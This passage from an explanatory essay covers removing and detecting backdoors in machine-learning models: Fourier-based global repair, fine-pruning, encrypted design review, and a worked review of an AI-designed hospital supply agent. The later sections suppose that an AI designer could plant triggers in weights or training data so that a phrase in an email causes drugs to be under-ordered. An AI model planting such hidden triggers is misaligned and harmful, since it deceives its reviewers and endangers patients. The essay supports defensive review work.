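Global mitigation, by contrast, builds a replacement for the suspect model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which indicates whether an odd number of 1s fall in a particular set of positions. A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every weight is either zero or at least some number τ in size. Suppose that τ is 0.3 and that the average squared errors of the suspect model and of the best Fourier-heavy function are both at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025. Each parity's weights in the two then differ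 by at most 0.1. A parity with a nonzero weight in the Fourier-heavy function therefore has a weight of at least 0.2 in size in the suspect model, and any other parity has at most 0.1. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can query the model and list the parities in the first group. The list is practically certain to be the same for every model the attacker could have submitted. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights of the listed parities from correctly labelled data.

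Global mitigation can take far less computation than learning a function from random examples. For decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, which are Fourier-heavy with τ = 1/512, a standard learning method takes on the order of 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, steps, while global mitigation takes polynomial time. However, the theorem requires a suspect model that is wrong on fewer than about one input in 38 million.

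These guarantees hold when the attacker chooses the trigger, which the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues doesn't allow. But they assume that the attacker has no control over the distribution of inputs or the correct answers. The repair is also more robust than averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. An attacker can defeat averaging by corrupting all the inputs near the trigger, which hardly affects the model's overall accuracy.

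The method works only if the correct answers have some structure. Without it, queries to the suspect model are no more useful than ordinary labelled examples, and the defender might as well train a new model. In his April 2026 lecture, Vafa still listed three open questions: what structure is necessary, how well the method works in practice, and whether natural language has any suitable structure. The guarantees therefore don't yet cover agents that work with text.

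Other removal methods apply to ordinary neural networks but lack such proofs. One of them, *fine-pruning*, deletes units that clean data rarely activate and then briefly retrains the network. *TARE* (2026) concludes that whether a defense removes a backdoor depends on the experimental setup, not on the method alone. In one test, the researchers kept the model, the poisoning and the pruning the same and changed only how much clean data the defender had. The reported harm to the model shrank steadily to zero, while the measured removal stayed within half a point. *TARE* recommends also running each defense on a never-poisoned twin of the model, which a reviewer who receives one suspect network usually doesn't have.

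### Checking an encrypted design

Some designers will refuse to reveal their code, for example to protect trade secrets. Cai and colleagues propose a compromise. In their example, a carmaker buys an engine component from a supplier and later needs a government agency to approve the whole car, but neither company wants to disclose settings that took years to perfect.

The designer describes the system as a set of tables like the one above, without loops, and publishes only a diagram of which table feeds which. The tables and the values that pass between them stay encrypted. The reviewer uses the diagram to choose test inputs, and fully homomorphic encryption lets the encrypted tables process them. The reviewer accepts the design if all the results agree with a public specification.

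To guard against designers who may cheat, Cai and colleagues add *commitments*, which bind someone to a value without revealing it. Anyone can check afterwards that the reviewer carried out the verification properly, and the two sides don't need a trusted intermediary.

All the evidence still comes from tests. A table row that responds to a single 128-bit input will pass unless one of the tests happens to contain that input. Encryption also hides the long unexplained constant that might have made a reader suspicious. The method can show that a secret design behaves as specified in ordinary use, but it can't replace readable code when the designer may have planted a backdoor.

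### A worked review

Suppose an AI system designs an agent that orders supplies for a hospital. The agent has a planner, written in 20,000 lines of ordinary code, and a neural network with a billion parameters. The network reads messages from wards and suppliers and recommends orders, and the planner decides whether to place them. The reviewer can apply different demands to different parts:

| Part | Demand | What it settles | What stays open |
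|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rules | Table format | When the agent may place an order | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Rest of the planner | Explained constants and a proof | That stated limits always hold | Harm within those limits |
| Weights | Training record and a new training run | That nobody edited the weights or rigged the random numbers | What the network learned from its data |
| Numerical forecasts | Repair | Planted errors, if the pattern is known | Recommendations based on text |

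The reviewer first requires limits on the connection between the planner and the network. The network can return only an item from a list of 200 and a quantity, and the planner never runs the network's output as code. The planner may place at most 20 orders a day, each for at most $5,000. The designer must prove that these limits hold for every possible recommendation, so nobody has to understand the network's weights. Even if an attacker controlled the network completely, the planner could spend no more than $100,000 a day.

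The weights take up 2 gigabytes, and nobody can explain them individually. The reviewer therefore asks for the training program and data, and retrains the network with new random numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For 20 billion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about three and a half days on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Using the new weights instead of the submitted ones removes any backdoor that the designer wrote into the weights or hid in the original random numbers.

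Retraining is practical only because the network is fairly small. A network with a thousand times as many parameters, trained on a thousand times as much text, would need a million times as much computation. A short cryptographic proof of honest training would be much more convenient, but nobody can yet produce one efficiently for a network of that size.

The training data is a bigger problem. If the AI system wrote or selected the data, it could have included examples that teach the network to react to a certain phrase, and the new training run would reproduce this backdoor. Kaneko's method could reconstruct the rule only if the reviewer already had examples of triggers, and it doesn't cover inputs that the designer tuned to the rule. The reviewer could collect independent data at considerable expense, but that might not prevent a harmful tendency that nobody planted, since similar training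 could produce it again.

Repair has a small role here. The daily use of surgical gloves might be nearly linear in 100 numbers, such as admissions and planned operations, but the theorem also requires inputs spread evenly over a region, and hospital records are not spread that way. With only 100 variables, it would be simpler for the reviewer to fit a new forecast to a few years of records than to repair the old one. No known repair method comes with a guarantee for the recommendations that the network bases on messages.

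Suppose that a phrase in a supplier's email makes the network recommend too little of one drug. Every order is within the limits and the agent spends less than usual, so the proof still holds even though the hospital runs out of the drug. The reviewer could prevent this by also requiring the planner to keep a minimum stock of every drug, but only after recognizing that ordering too little is a danger.
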